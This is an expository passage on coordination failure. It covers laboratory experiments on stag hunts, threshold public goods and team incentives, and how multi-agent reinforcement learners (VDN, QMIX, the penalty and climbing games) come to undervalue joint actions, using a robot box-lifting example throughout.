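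The players understood the game well enough. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% reached an effort of 1 within five rounds, despite the earlier run of near-perfect coordination.

Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Of the pairs that stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. A student who moves from effort 1 to effort 7 could gain $0.60 or lose $0.60, so p* is one-half. The move is worthwhile in a pair if the partner is slightly more likely than not to choose 7, whereas in a group of fifteen each of the others would have to be about 95% likely to choose it.

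Group size is only part of the explanation. When the experimenters changed the pairings every round, effort varied with no clear trend. A player with a permanent partner has a reason to accept a loss now to encourage higher effort later. Changing partners every round removes most of that reason.

It also matters that one person could spoil the result for everyone. In related experiments that Crawford describes, members of nine-person groups earned more when the group's *median* effort was high and lost money if their own effort was far from it. These groups almost always settled at the median of their first round, whether it was high or low, instead of falling to the lowest effort. One cautious member can't pull the median down alone. A lift that needs every robot is more like the minimum game, while a lift that needs only some of them can still succeed if a few hold back.

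### Stag hunts with different incentives

Games with the same p* can produce different behaviour, although a higher p* should make people more cautious. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, had 192 people play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. In all three games, hunting stag together paid 45, hunting it alone paid 0, and p* was 0.8. The games differed in how much a player gained by choosing the better action. For instance, against a partner who hunted stag 90% of the time, choosing stag over hare was worth 1.5 on average in one game and 5 in another. When the gain was larger, people responded more strongly to earlier rounds and ended up hunting hare more often. That makes sense if most groups start below the threshold, since a stronger incentive then pushes them towards hare faster.

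In Battalio and colleagues' games, hare also became relatively safer as the incentive grew, because its payoff varied less with the partner's choice. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separated the two factors in a retest. A larger incentive did not change how often people chose stag when the relative riskiness of the actions stayed the same, but changing the relative riskiness had a large effect when the incentive stayed the same. The retest did confirm that stronger incentives make people more responsive to the history of play.

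Dal Bó and colleagues combined the data from eight stag hunt experiments, with 970 participants, and added one of their own. In the new experiment, 70 students played sixteen stag hunts in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Four of the games differed only in the payoff for hunting stag alone. In these four, each player got 90 if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare, and a player who hunted hare while the partner hunted stag got 45.

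| Payoff for hunting stag alone | p* | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 84% | 96% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 43% | 19% |

Lowering the lone payoff reduced cooperation from the first round, and the gap grew with experience. But risk dominance did not predict exactly when students would abandon stag. With a lone payoff of 20, stag was still risk-dominant, yet most students had abandoned it by the end. In another of the sixteen games, p* was 0.8, and half the students still chose stag in the last round. Results also varied between groups playing the same game. In one game where stag was risk-dominant, the share of students choosing it rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

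Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that the size of the stag outcome's basin is a better, though still rough, guide to whether players choose stag than risk dominance alone. In the earlier experiments, when stag was not risk-dominant, the share of players choosing it in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100% across sessions. The setting also had a large effect, as students who played a single game chose stag much more often than students who played the same game alongside fifteen other games.

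People may avoid the stag because they doubt their partner, even if they don't particularly dislike variable payoffs. To test whether people play safe because they dislike risk, Dal Bó and colleagues paid some participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method meant to remove the effect of risk aversion. By the last round, these participants chose stag about as often as the others in all sixteen games.

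### Raising the reward after a group has failed

A group that has already failed has to overcome its own history as well as the risk. Cooper and Brandts (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether better incentives could get groups out of this position. Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, describes the experiment in detail. Four "employees" of a firm each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. Each was paid

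200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the group),

where B was a bonus rate. The groups stayed together for 30 rounds, and everyone could see all four choices after each round.

For the first ten rounds, the bonus B was 6. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 if anyone stayed at 0, and gained only 10 if all three colleagues went up too. The lowest effort was 0 in 71% of these rounds. The experimenters then raised B to 8, 10 or 14. An employee gains on average from going up only if the chance that all three colleagues will do the same exceeds 5/B. If the colleagues choose independently, this gives the following thresholds.

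| Bonus rate | All three must go up with probability above | Each must go up with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% |
| 8 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 36% | 71% |

(Brandts gives 5/11 and 76% for the highest bonus, but the payoffs imply 5/14 and 71%.)

All three increases raised effort, but the larger ones did not raise it more. In rounds 16 to 20, the groups with a bonus of 14 had the lowest average of the three. That ordering may be due to chance, since there were only ten groups each at 8 and 10, but there is no sign that effort follows the thresholds in the table.

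How far a group recovered depended on how many members sharply raised their effort at once. Of the groups stuck at 0 when the bonus rose, nine had just one member who went up by 20 hours or more in the next round. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort in those groups averaged about 16 hours, compared with 30 in the five groups where all four members had gone up by that much. The higher bonus seems to have worked partly as a signal that it was time to try. But Brandts and Cooper (2004), in the working-paper version of *A Change Would Do You Good*, report that pausing the game and announcing the same bonus again did not help the groups recover.

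The improvement often persisted after the bonus was cut. Among groups whose bonus had gone up to 14, a cut to 10 did not lower average effort. A cut back to 6 reduced it sharply, though not to its original level. In six groups, someone responded to the cut to 6 by putting in less effort than the group's previous minimum. Two of these groups recovered, and in both the other members had kept their effort up. In the other four, at least one colleague then reduced their effort too.

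In a later experiment, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of 86 firms by the tenth round. Human managers then took over, setting the bonus and able to send non-binding messages. Brandts reports that the firms generally recovered better the more communication was possible. Aumann's objection is weak for these employees, because someone who works 0 hours gets 200 whatever the others do.

Brandts and Cooper also tried to reproduce the first experiment with simulated employees, including some that followed standard models of learning. None of the models matched the real employees' strong response to a higher bonus. Simulated employees that did not react at first tended to keep their effort low, which brought their groups' effort back down. But many of the real employees who hesitated raised their effort a few rounds later, after seeing others do so.

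## Free-riding and fear of failure as separate reasons not to act

The employees in Brandts and Cooper's experiments couldn't free-ride on their colleagues, because the bonus depended on the lowest effort in the group. Anyone who held back to protect their pay did so because they doubted that the others would work enough hours. When a task needs only part of the group, an agent can also hold back because it is confident that the others will succeed without it.

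The same two motives distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) attributes defection to fear alone in the stag hunt, and to both fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can also gain by defecting against a cooperator.

A lift that needs every robot gives no opening for free-riding, as long as the reward is worth the effort. Suppose each lifter pays an effort cost c whether or not the lift succeeds, and a failed lift costs each lifter a further P. If Q is the chance that all the other robots lift, lifting brings

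QR − (1 − Q)P − c,

and abstaining brings 0. The value of lifting rises with Q, and when the others are certain to lift it is R − c, which is positive if R exceeds c. So a robot that abstains must think Q is too low. Once the team has a robot to spare, the comparison changes. A robot that is certain of the others gets R − c if it lifts and R if it doesn't, so it saves c by standing still.

### Three robots and a box that needs two

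Suppose two robots are enough to lift a box and a third is available. All three receive R if the lift succeeds, each lifter loses c, and a robot that lifts alone also loses P. Take one robot, and let each of the other two lift independently with probability q. That robot's lift can be futile, critical or redundant.

| The other two | Probability | You lift | You abstain | Gain from lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
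| Neither lifts (futile) | (1 − q)² | −P − c | 0 | −P − c |
| Exactly one lifts (critical) | 2q(1 − q) | R − c | 0 | R − c |
| Both lift (redundant) | q² | R − c | R | −c |

The robot pays c in every row, so lifting is the better choice if

2q(1 − q)R − (1 − q)²P − c > 0.

With R = 1, P = 0.3 and c = 0.1, three values of q give the following results.

| q | Futile | Critical | Redundant | Average gain from lifting |
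|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81% | 18% | 1% | −0.163 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 25% | +0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | −0.006 |

Lifting is worthwhile for the robot only if q is between about 0.18 and 0.95. At q = 0.1, the robot abstains for fear of failure, since its lift would probably be futile. At q = 0.5, it lifts. At q = 0.95, it abstains again, this time to free-ride.

Removing the penalty eliminates only the fear of failure. With P at 0, the gain from lifting at q = 0.1 becomes +0.08, and the lower limit drops from 18% to 5%. The upper limit hardly moves, because a robot with two reliable partners almost never lifts alone and so rarely incurs the penalty. Paying the reward only to robots that lifted instead removes the incentive to free-ride. At q = 0.95 the gain from lifting rises to almost 0.9, but the lower limit falls only to 17%.

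The team can earn more with one robot idle. Its total is 2.8 if two robots lift and one abstains, against 2.7 if all three lift. This arrangement is stable, since either lifter would lose 0.9 by stopping and the idle robot would lose 0.1 by joining in. The difficulty is deciding which robot stays out. If they can't agree, and each lifts just often enough that the others are indifferent between lifting and abstaining, each lifts about 95% of the time and together they still lift the box in 99% of attempts.

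Free-riding does more harm when lifting takes more effort. With c at 0.4, the upper limit falls to 69%, and three robots that each lift that often would fail almost a quarter of the time. When c is above about 0.43, lifting isn't worthwhile at any value of q, although two robots that lifted together would each keep more than half of their reward.

### Removing one motive at a time

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues tested the two motives by changing the payoffs in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986). They gave $5 to each member of a group of seven strangers, who decided once, in private, whether to keep it or contribute it. If enough contributed (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received a further $10, including those who had kept their $5. If too few contributed, the contributors lost their money.

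In the refund version, contributors got their $5 back if the group fell short, so they had no reason to fear losing it. In the enforced version, which Dawes and colleagues call "fair share", everyone in a successful group ended up with $10, so nobody could gain by free-riding. The table shows how much better or worse off a person was, in dollars, for contributing.

| | Futile | Critical | Redundant |
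|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −5 | +5 | −5 |
| Refund | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| Enforced | −5 | +5 | 0 |

Over three runs, 51% of people contributed in the standard version, 58% with a refund and 87% with enforcement. Preventing free-riding therefore raised the contribution rate about five times as much as removing the risk of losing money on a futile contribution, even though futile and redundant contributions both cost $5.

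Dawes and colleagues had predicted this because people who expect a refund to persuade the others have less reason to contribute themselves, which makes the refund less likely to work. With a refund, contributing pays on average only if the contribution is more likely to be critical than redundant. With enforcement, it pays if the contribution is more likely to be critical than futile, so confidence that others will contribute can only strengthen the reason to contribute.

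People's estimates partly fit this account. In one run, which needed five contributors, participants in the standard version put the chance of a futile contribution at 47% on average, and those with a refund put it at 27%. But the estimated chance of a redundant contribution was also higher with a refund, at 48% compared with 32%, while the estimated chance of a critical one was about the same. Expected earnings don't explain all the choices. Participants who contributed with a refund thought their money was much more likely to be redundant than critical, so by their own estimates they would have earned more by keeping it.

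The experiment gives weaker evidence against refunds than the percentages suggest. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) point out in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* that the refund's effect was positive but not statistically significant. With 25 standard groups and 19 refund groups, a gap of seven percentage points is little more than one standard error, and the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 18 points.

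Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) ran a similar comparison in *Provision of step-level public goods*. Twelve groups of five people played many rounds, and each group needed three contributors to succeed. Fear of failure and the temptation to free-ride both reduced contributions, but the temptation to free-ride had the larger effect.

That ranking comes from groups that could succeed without every member contributing. Van de Kragt and colleagues (1986), who included members of the original team, also tested five groups of five in which everyone had to contribute, so nobody could free-ride. Only 64% contributed, and none of the groups succeeded. With the same $5 and $10 at stake, contributing was worthwhile only if each of the other four members was at least 84% likely to contribute. The actual rate was lower, so people had good reason to keep their money.

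Discussion helped with both problems. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes let twelve groups discuss the standard game before playing. Every group chose who would contribute, most often by lottery, and everyone chosen did so. Ten groups picked exactly the number required, which made each contribution critical and left the chosen members no chance to free-ride. The agreement also gave them grounds to trust one another. In the 1986 experiment, choosing contributors by lot did not ensure success. The experimenters drew five potential contributors from each group of nine, and all five had to give. Only six of eleven groups succeeded without discussion, compared with all eleven with it.

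In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed if a required fraction of members take part, where each member privately knows their own cost of doing so. They prove that a simple organisation based on volunteers is close to the best possible in large groups. But even then, the chance of success can tend to either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls as the group grows.

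### When refunds work

Refunds work better when people play repeatedly. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, gave ten people ten tokens each per round, usually for 25 rounds. In most sessions they could contribute any number of their tokens. Everyone received a reward if the total reached a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens.

In one session with a threshold of 50 and a small reward of 7.5 tokens each, contributions began at an average of 39 and had almost vanished by the last five rounds. In a session with the same payoffs and a refund, they stayed between 45 and 50 throughout, though the group reached the threshold in only 7 of the 25 rounds. Cadsby and Maynes explain that players still tried to get away with giving less, but the refund removed the fear that made others respond by giving nothing, so the group kept trying.

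This may explain why Dawes and colleagues found so little effect. Their participants decided only once, so they could not see a group fail and then give up. Cadsby and Maynes also ran sessions in which people had to give all ten tokens or none, as in the earlier experiment. With a threshold of 50 and a refund, the three groups succeeded in 4, 8 and 10 of their 25 rounds. Without a refund, no group offered the same rewards succeeded more than three times.

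The benefit of a refund also depended on how much people had at risk. At a threshold of 75, a refund raised total contributions in the last five rounds by about 60 tokens. At 50 it raised them by about 24, and at 25 the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the threshold discouraged contributions when there was no refund, but had no clear effect when there was one.

List and Lucking-Reiley tested this outside the laboratory by writing to 3,000 Florida households on behalf of a university research centre. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. Three groups would get their money back if donations fell short. Those groups gave 21% more in total than the other three, but had almost the same number of donors (91 against 92). A single $250 gift accounted for nearly half of the difference in money raised.

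The refund may have mattered little because a donation to a failed appeal would not be wasted even without one. The centre told donors who weren't offered a refund that it would spend the money on other running costs if it couldn't buy the computer. The amount the centre already had when it asked for donations had a much larger effect. Total donations rose from $581 to $3,260 when it had covered 67% of the cost in advance instead of 10%.

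A guarantee can solve the whole problem if fear is the only obstacle. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012), a study of legal remedies for coordination problems, gives the example of two depositors with $100 each in a shaky bank. If both leave their money in, each gains $10 in interest. If both withdraw, each loses $50. If only one withdraws, that depositor breaks even and the other loses everything. Leaving the money in is worthwhile only if the other depositor is more than 5/6 likely to do the same. Deposit insurance guarantees the $10 to anyone who leaves their money in, whatever the other depositor does, so neither has any reason to withdraw. Neither can free-ride, because withdrawing means giving up the interest.

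For goods that benefit people who didn't pay, Lee considers two ways to strengthen a refund. One is to require everyone to contribute before anyone's pledge becomes binding. This stops free-riding by making every contribution necessary, but it lets one holdout block the project. The other is a contract proposed by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, which pays contributors a bonus on top of the refund if the project fails. According to Lee, the bonus makes signing up worthwhile whatever the others do.

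The three-robot example shows that this isn't always true. If a lone lifter received a bonus of 0.2 instead of the 0.3 penalty, the bonus would more than cover the effort cost of 0.1, so a robot would lift even if it were certain that the others wouldn't. But at q = 0.95 a lone lift is so unlikely that the bonus adds almost nothing, and the robot still does slightly better by abstaining.

### Sharing the output of a team

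Free-riding can also persist when there is no threshold to reach and every extra bit of effort raises output. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied workers who produce something together and split the proceeds. Suppose three partners share their income equally, and one of them could bring in another $12 by working an extra hour, which that partner would do for anything over $6. The extra hour would benefit the group as a whole, but the partner doesn't work it because their share of the income would be only $4.

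Changing the shares doesn't solve this. Georgiadis, in *Module 8*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual argument. Let Y be total output and sᵢ(Y) the pay of worker i. For the team as a whole, a worker should keep adding effort until the extra output no longer exceeds its cost. Left to choose, the worker stops when their *own* share of the extra output no longer exceeds that cost. The two stopping points coincide only if

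sᵢ′(Y) = 1 for every worker i,

which means that each worker receives the whole of every extra dollar. But if the team pays out exactly what it produces, the workers' shares of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar. With two or more workers, both conditions can't hold.

Border points out in *Moral hazard in teams* that this calculation is not a full proof, because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output. Pay could jump when the team hits a target. Holmstrom's result also covers such rules, but showing this requires a different proof.

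The solution is to stop requiring total pay to equal output. Suppose the three partners should produce $300. An outsider could promise each of them the full output minus $200, or $100 each if they all work properly. A partner who skips the hour now saves $6 but loses $12, because output falls to $288 and each partner receives $88. The outsider keeps the remaining $24. The outsider therefore profits when the team does badly, which Georgiadis notes creates a motive for sabotage. Holmstrom argues that firms with separate owners have an advantage over partnerships because someone has to run such schemes.

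A team can also set a target and fine everyone if the team misses it. This prevents free-riding, because a single shirker triggers the fine, but it brings back the fear of failure. A worker who expects a colleague to fall short expects to be fined anyway, and may as well save the effort.

Designers of learning agents can set rewards more freely than a firm can, because they can copy a simulated reward and give every agent the full value of what the team achieves.

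### Unequal pay for identical agents

Even if a scheme pays each agent enough to work when the others work, agents may still shirk for fear that the others will. In *Incentives and Discrimination*, Winter (2003) found that the cheapest scheme that rules out this bad equilibrium may pay identical agents different amounts for the same work.

Suppose two agents can each work, at a personal cost of $10, or shirk at no cost. Their project has a 10% chance of success if neither works, 30% if one does and 80% if both do. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded and pays each agent a bonus if it did.

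If the other agent works, working raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, so a bonus of $20 is just enough to cover the effort. If the other shirks, working adds only 20 points, and the bonus has to be $50. With a bonus of slightly more than $20 each, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. Each agent expects to earn about $6 if both work and $2 if both shirk, so both shirking is a coordination failure.

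The employer could rule it out by offering both agents slightly more than $50, but only one of them needs that much. An agent offered that bonus will work whatever the other does. Knowing this, the other will work for just over $20. Both agents working is then the only equilibrium, and the total bonus is about $70 instead of $100.

The saving depends on each agent's effort being worth more when the other works. Winter proves that the best scheme pays every agent a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning each additional worker adds more to the chance of success than the one before. A joint lift is an extreme case because a lone lifter achieves nothing.

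If the second agent can see what the first has done, the employer can pay even less. The first agent knows that the second will copy its choice, so working raises the chance of success from 10% to 80%. A bonus of about $14.30 is enough to make the first agent work, and $20 is enough for the second. (Georgiadis says the first agent receives more than the second, but the formulas in the notes give the reverse.) The total, about $34, is less than the $40 at which shirking was still an equilibrium.

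Unequal pay can also reduce free-riding. In *Free Riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, Yildirim (2025) analyses projects that take time and on which one agent's effort can fully replace another's. Agents on such projects are tempted to put off work and leave it to their colleagues. Paying identical agents unequally can limit the delay by creating a leader who overworks, though the others still do less than their share.

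## How learners come to undervalue the joint action

Learning agents usually have to find out by trying what reward each outcome brings, whereas an employer can tell agents in advance. In a joint task, the reward for an action also depends on what the partner does at the same moment. Two robots can therefore learn a low value for lifting even when the reward for lifting together is large and neither would gain by leaving the work to the other.

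### Relative overgeneralisation

An agent can score its actions in more than one way. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish average-based learners from maximum-based ones. If the partner has m possible actions b₁ to bₘ, an average-based learner scores its own action a as

[R(a, b₁) + … + R(a, bₘ)] / m,

while a maximum-based learner takes the largest of those m rewards. Relative overgeneralisation occurs when learners settle on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone because its actions have the higher average. In the earlier example with a private penalty of 3, lifting averages −1 but has a maximum of 1, while staying still scores 0 on both. An average-based robot stays still and a maximum-based robot lifts, so the mistake depends on the learner as well as on the game.

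Risk dominance depends only on the game. It favours the same action as an average-based learner when there are two actions, but not always when there are more. If two robots share a penalty of 0.3 and the reward is 1, p* is 0.19, so lifting together is risk-dominant. But a partner that picks at random among six actions lifts only 17% of the time, so an average-based robot learns to be lazy. Conversely, if the partner already lifts 90% of the time, a robot learns to lift even in a game with a p* of 3/4, where staying still is risk-dominant.

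Relative overgeneralisation also differs from non-stationarity, the problem that a partner who is still learning keeps changing the value of every action. If the partner in the same example never learns and always chooses at random, nothing changes over time, and the robot's estimate for lifting settles at −1. That estimate is accurate for this partner but would be badly wrong for one that had learned to lift.

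### The penalty game

The standard test cases come from Claus and Boutilier. In their penalty game, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the corresponding cell of the payoff matrix. The penalty k is zero or negative.

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **You: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **You: C** | k | 0 | 10 |

The two best outcomes are both agents choosing A and both choosing C. The penalty applies when one agent chooses A and the other chooses C, as if each robot had started to lift a different box. B is safe because it never brings a penalty.

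Against a partner choosing at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3. The good actions therefore look better than the safe one only if

10 + k > 2, or k > −8.

At a penalty of −100, A and C average −30.

Claus and Boutilier varied k from 0 to −100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the best outcomes, and at −100 they were almost certain to end up at B. The break-even point of −8 holds only on average, so chance also affects each run. With a small penalty, an agent can easily have a few lucky matches early and keep choosing A or C.

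These agents were joint-action learners, though Claus and Boutilier report the same general pattern for independent learners. Joint-action learners can learn accurately that both choosing A yields 10, but, as in the box task, they average over what they expect their partner to do. Both agents can therefore value the better outcome correctly and still keep choosing B.

Claus and Boutilier tried three rules that use this stored information more optimistically. The table shows how each rule scores A and B for an agent that expects its partner to choose at random.

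| Rule | Score of an action | A, k = −10 | A, k = −100 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Expected reward | 0 | −30 | 0.67 |
| Optimistic | Best possible reward | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted | Best possible reward × chance that the partner matches | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Combined | Half the best possible reward + half the expected reward | 5 | −10 | 1.33 |

In tests with a penalty of −10, agents using the normal rule sometimes reached a best outcome and sometimes settled on B. The optimistic rule did badly because it scores both A and C at 10, which gives agents no way to choose between them. Two agents that each pick A or C with equal probability mismatch half the time and average 0, less than the 2 they could get from B. Agents using the weighted and combined rules reached a best outcome every time, and those using the combined rule earned more while learning.

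A penalty of −10 is a mild test because it is only just past the break-even point. With a penalty of −100, the combined rule would initially score A below B. The weight on the best possible reward would have to rise from 0.5 to about 0.8 for A to score higher.

All three rules need a value for each joint action. Claus and Boutilier thought little could be done for independent learners, but later methods such as hysteretic and lenient learning help them by giving less weight to bad results.

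### The climbing game

The climbing game has a single best outcome, worth 11, and a harsh penalty next to it.

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **You: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **You: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If your partner chooses at random, your average reward is −6.3 for A, −5.7 for B and 1.7 for C. Your partner's averages also favour C, so you both start by choosing it and receive 5. You can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and your partner can raise it to 7 by doing the same. The reward stays at 7 because reaching 11 requires you both to switch to A at the same time, and if only one of you switches, the reward falls to −30. Claus and Boutilier's agents followed exactly this path.

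Even the two small improvements can take a long time. An agent discovers that B is better only by exploring while its partner keeps playing the same action, and exploration becomes rarer as training goes on. A joint-action learner that has seen its partner choose C many times also needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects another action. In early experiments, Claus and Boutilier found it useful to base these expectations only on recent rounds.

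They also state that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep exploring, but less and less, and their learning rates shrink suitably. In the climbing game, both agents choosing B is an equilibrium, so this convergence result does not rule out that outcome.

### Shadowed equilibria

According to *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems* (Fulda and Ventura, 2007), learners undervalue the joint action because each independent learner records the reward for a joint action under its own action alone. Its estimate for each action therefore combines successes and failures that occurred with different moves by its partners. Fulda and Ventura call the result action shadowing, in which one action looks better than another that could have led to a higher reward. They expect it particularly in tasks that penalise failed attempts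 at coordination.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give a related definition. An outcome shadows an equilibrium if the worst reward when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst reward when one agent deviates from that outcome. In the climbing game, the reward can fall to −30 if one agent deviates from (A, A), but only to 0 if one agent deviates from (C, C). (C, C) therefore shadows (A, A), even though (C, C) is not itself an equilibrium.

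This definition doesn't match relative overgeneralisation exactly. A shadowed equilibrium is a warning sign, but average payoffs determine which action a learner comes to prefer. In the penalty game, B shadows the best outcomes at any negative k, but the averages favour B only when k is below −8. In the lifting task with a shared penalty, the team receives the same penalty P whether one robot departs alone from the joint lift or from joint laziness. Laziness therefore doesn't shadow the joint lift, yet robots with six actions can still undervalue lifting.

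Matignon and colleagues list shadowed equilibria as one of five separate obstacles to coordination.

| Obstacle | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | There are several best outcomes, and the agents aim for different ones |
| Non-stationarity | The partner keeps learning, so the value of each action keeps changing |
| Stochasticity | Rewards vary by chance, which an agent can't tell apart from a change in its partner's behaviour |
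| Alter-exploration | One agent's exploration disturbs what the others have learned |
| Shadowed equilibria | Deviating alone from the best outcome costs more than deviating from an inferior one |

The obstacles vary in difficulty. When its penalty is set to zero, the penalty game still has two incompatible best outcomes, but ordinary independent Q-learners reached one of them in all 500 trials. The climbing game has only one best outcome, but it is shadowed, and these learners reached it in 16% of trials, even with the best exploration settings Matignon and colleagues could find.

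The simplest remedy, remembering only the best result of each action, fails when rewards are random. In one version of the climbing game, the agents receive either 14 or 0, with equal probability, when both choose B. The average is still 7, but a maximum-based learner records 14 and prefers B to A, which never brings more than 11.

Random rewards can also cause learners that use averages to fail. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to as many as five agents, with a penalty of −100. Independent Q-learners always found a best outcome when rewards were fixed. When the safe outcome's reward was randomly 12 or 6, they succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but only 6% with four and 10% with five. But this change also raised the average safe reward from 2 to 9, so agents that failed missed out on little reward.

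### Why value decomposition makes the same mistake

Value decomposition trains the team centrally, so it might seem able to avoid an error that comes from ignoring the partner. VDN, the simplest version, represents the value of a joint action as a sum:

Q(a₁, a₂) = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂).

Another widely used method, QMIX, combines the individual values with a more flexible function that never decreases when an individual value increases. With either method, the team's highest-valued joint action consists of each agent's own highest-valued action, so the agents can act separately after training.

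Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent that lifting is good only if the partner lifts. In VDN, switching from laziness to lifting changes the team's value by Q₁(lift) − Q₁(lazy), whatever the partner does. In the lifting task with a shared penalty, the switch should add R + P if the partner lifts and subtract P if it doesn't. In QMIX, the partner's action can affect the size of the change but not its sign.

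#### The best additive fit

VDN has to compromise, and its compromise reproduces the independent learner's ranking. Suppose the partner is lazy with probability p, independently of what the agent does, and training minimises the average squared error. At the minimum, the errors for each action must average zero, because otherwise adjusting that action's value would reduce the squared error. If M is the average of the partner's individual values, then

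Q₁(lift) + M = (1 − p)R − pP,

Q₁(lazy) + M = −(1 − p)P.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes M:

Q₁(lift) − Q₁(lazy) = [(1 − p)R − pP] − [−(1 − p)P].

The right-hand side is the average reward for lifting minus the average reward for laziness, the same comparison that produced the lifting threshold. VDN therefore prefers laziness exactly when an independent learner would. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result for any number of agents, if they choose independently and try every action with nonzero probability.

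The fitted values can be far from the true rewards. If two robots choose at random among six actions, with a reward of 1 and a shared penalty of 0.3, the best additive fit is:

| | True reward | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 1 | −0.111 |
| One lifts | −0.3 | −0.078 |
| Neither lifts | 0 | −0.044 |

The fit ranks the best joint action last. Random agents lift together only once in 36 attempts, so a large error on that action adds little to the average error.

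#### Several resting points

When agents mostly take their highest-valued action, the data they learn from depend on their current preferences. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that training can then settle on any of several outcomes, some of them poor. Suppose the two robots explore 20% of the time, choosing among all six actions. Each sees its partner lift 83% of the time if both currently prefer lifting, but only 3% of the time if both prefer a lazy action. In either case, the action they already prefer keeps the higher value. Robots that begin by choosing at random start out favouring a lazy action, and as each lifts less often, lifting looks worse to the other.

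Wan and colleagues derive the same formula for the team values learned by additive and monotonic methods, but it can't describe the best fit for every monotonic function. In the six-action example, a sufficiently flexible monotonic function could give the joint lift a value of 1 and every other combination about −0.086. It would rank lifting first, with roughly a third of the additive fit's squared error. So QMIX's restriction doesn't force the wrong choice here. But training adjusts the values gradually, from a starting point where lifting looks bad. Gupta and colleagues note that large penalties can lead both QMIX and VDN to undervalue the joint action.

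In response, QTRAN relaxes the restriction, Weighted QMIX gives good joint actions more weight, and methods based on coordination graphs learn values for small groups of agents.

### Penalty games with six agents

Learning a value for each pair or trio of agents doesn't reliably solve the problem. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using versions of the climbing and penalty games with six agents, three actions each and 729 joint actions.

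In one climbing game, the team receives 6 if all six agents choose A, nothing if only some do, and 3 if none do. Failure carries no penalty, but A still looks poor when the other five agents choose at random, because it averages 0.025 while B and C each average 0.395, sixteen times as much.

In one penalty game, the team receives 6 if everyone chooses A or everyone chooses C, and 3 if everyone chooses B. If only some choose B, it receives nothing, and if the agents split between A and C, it loses 6. When an agent's partners choose at random, A and C each average −0.74 and B averages 0.01.

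Castellini and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 random joint actions, then checked which joint action each network valued most. The table shows how far its true reward fell short of the maximum of 6, averaged over ten runs.

| What the networks learned | Loss, climbing game | Loss, penalty game |
|---|---|---|
| One value per agent, added up (VDN) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Values for every pair of agents | 0 | 6.0 |
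| Values for every trio of agents | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One value for each of the 729 joint actions | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Pairs solved the climbing game but did worse than VDN in the penalty game. In the climbing game, trios estimated the true rewards more accurately than pairs overall, but gave the best joint action a large negative value. A network can be accurate for almost all joint actions and still choose the wrong one. VDN, for example, ranked 726 of the 729 joint actions in the climbing game correctly, but not the best one.

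Learning a separate value for every joint action avoids the restriction, but it is slow because each combination came up only about 137 times in the 100,000 examples. The number of combinations also triples with every added agent. The training data were entirely random, so the experiment tests what these networks can represent under those conditions. Agents that gradually came to favour A would have produced more examples of success.

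### Policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods can make the same mistake. They make an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and many versions make it less likely if it earned less. A robot's lift can earn less than expected only because its partner stood still, and the update then makes lifting less likely.

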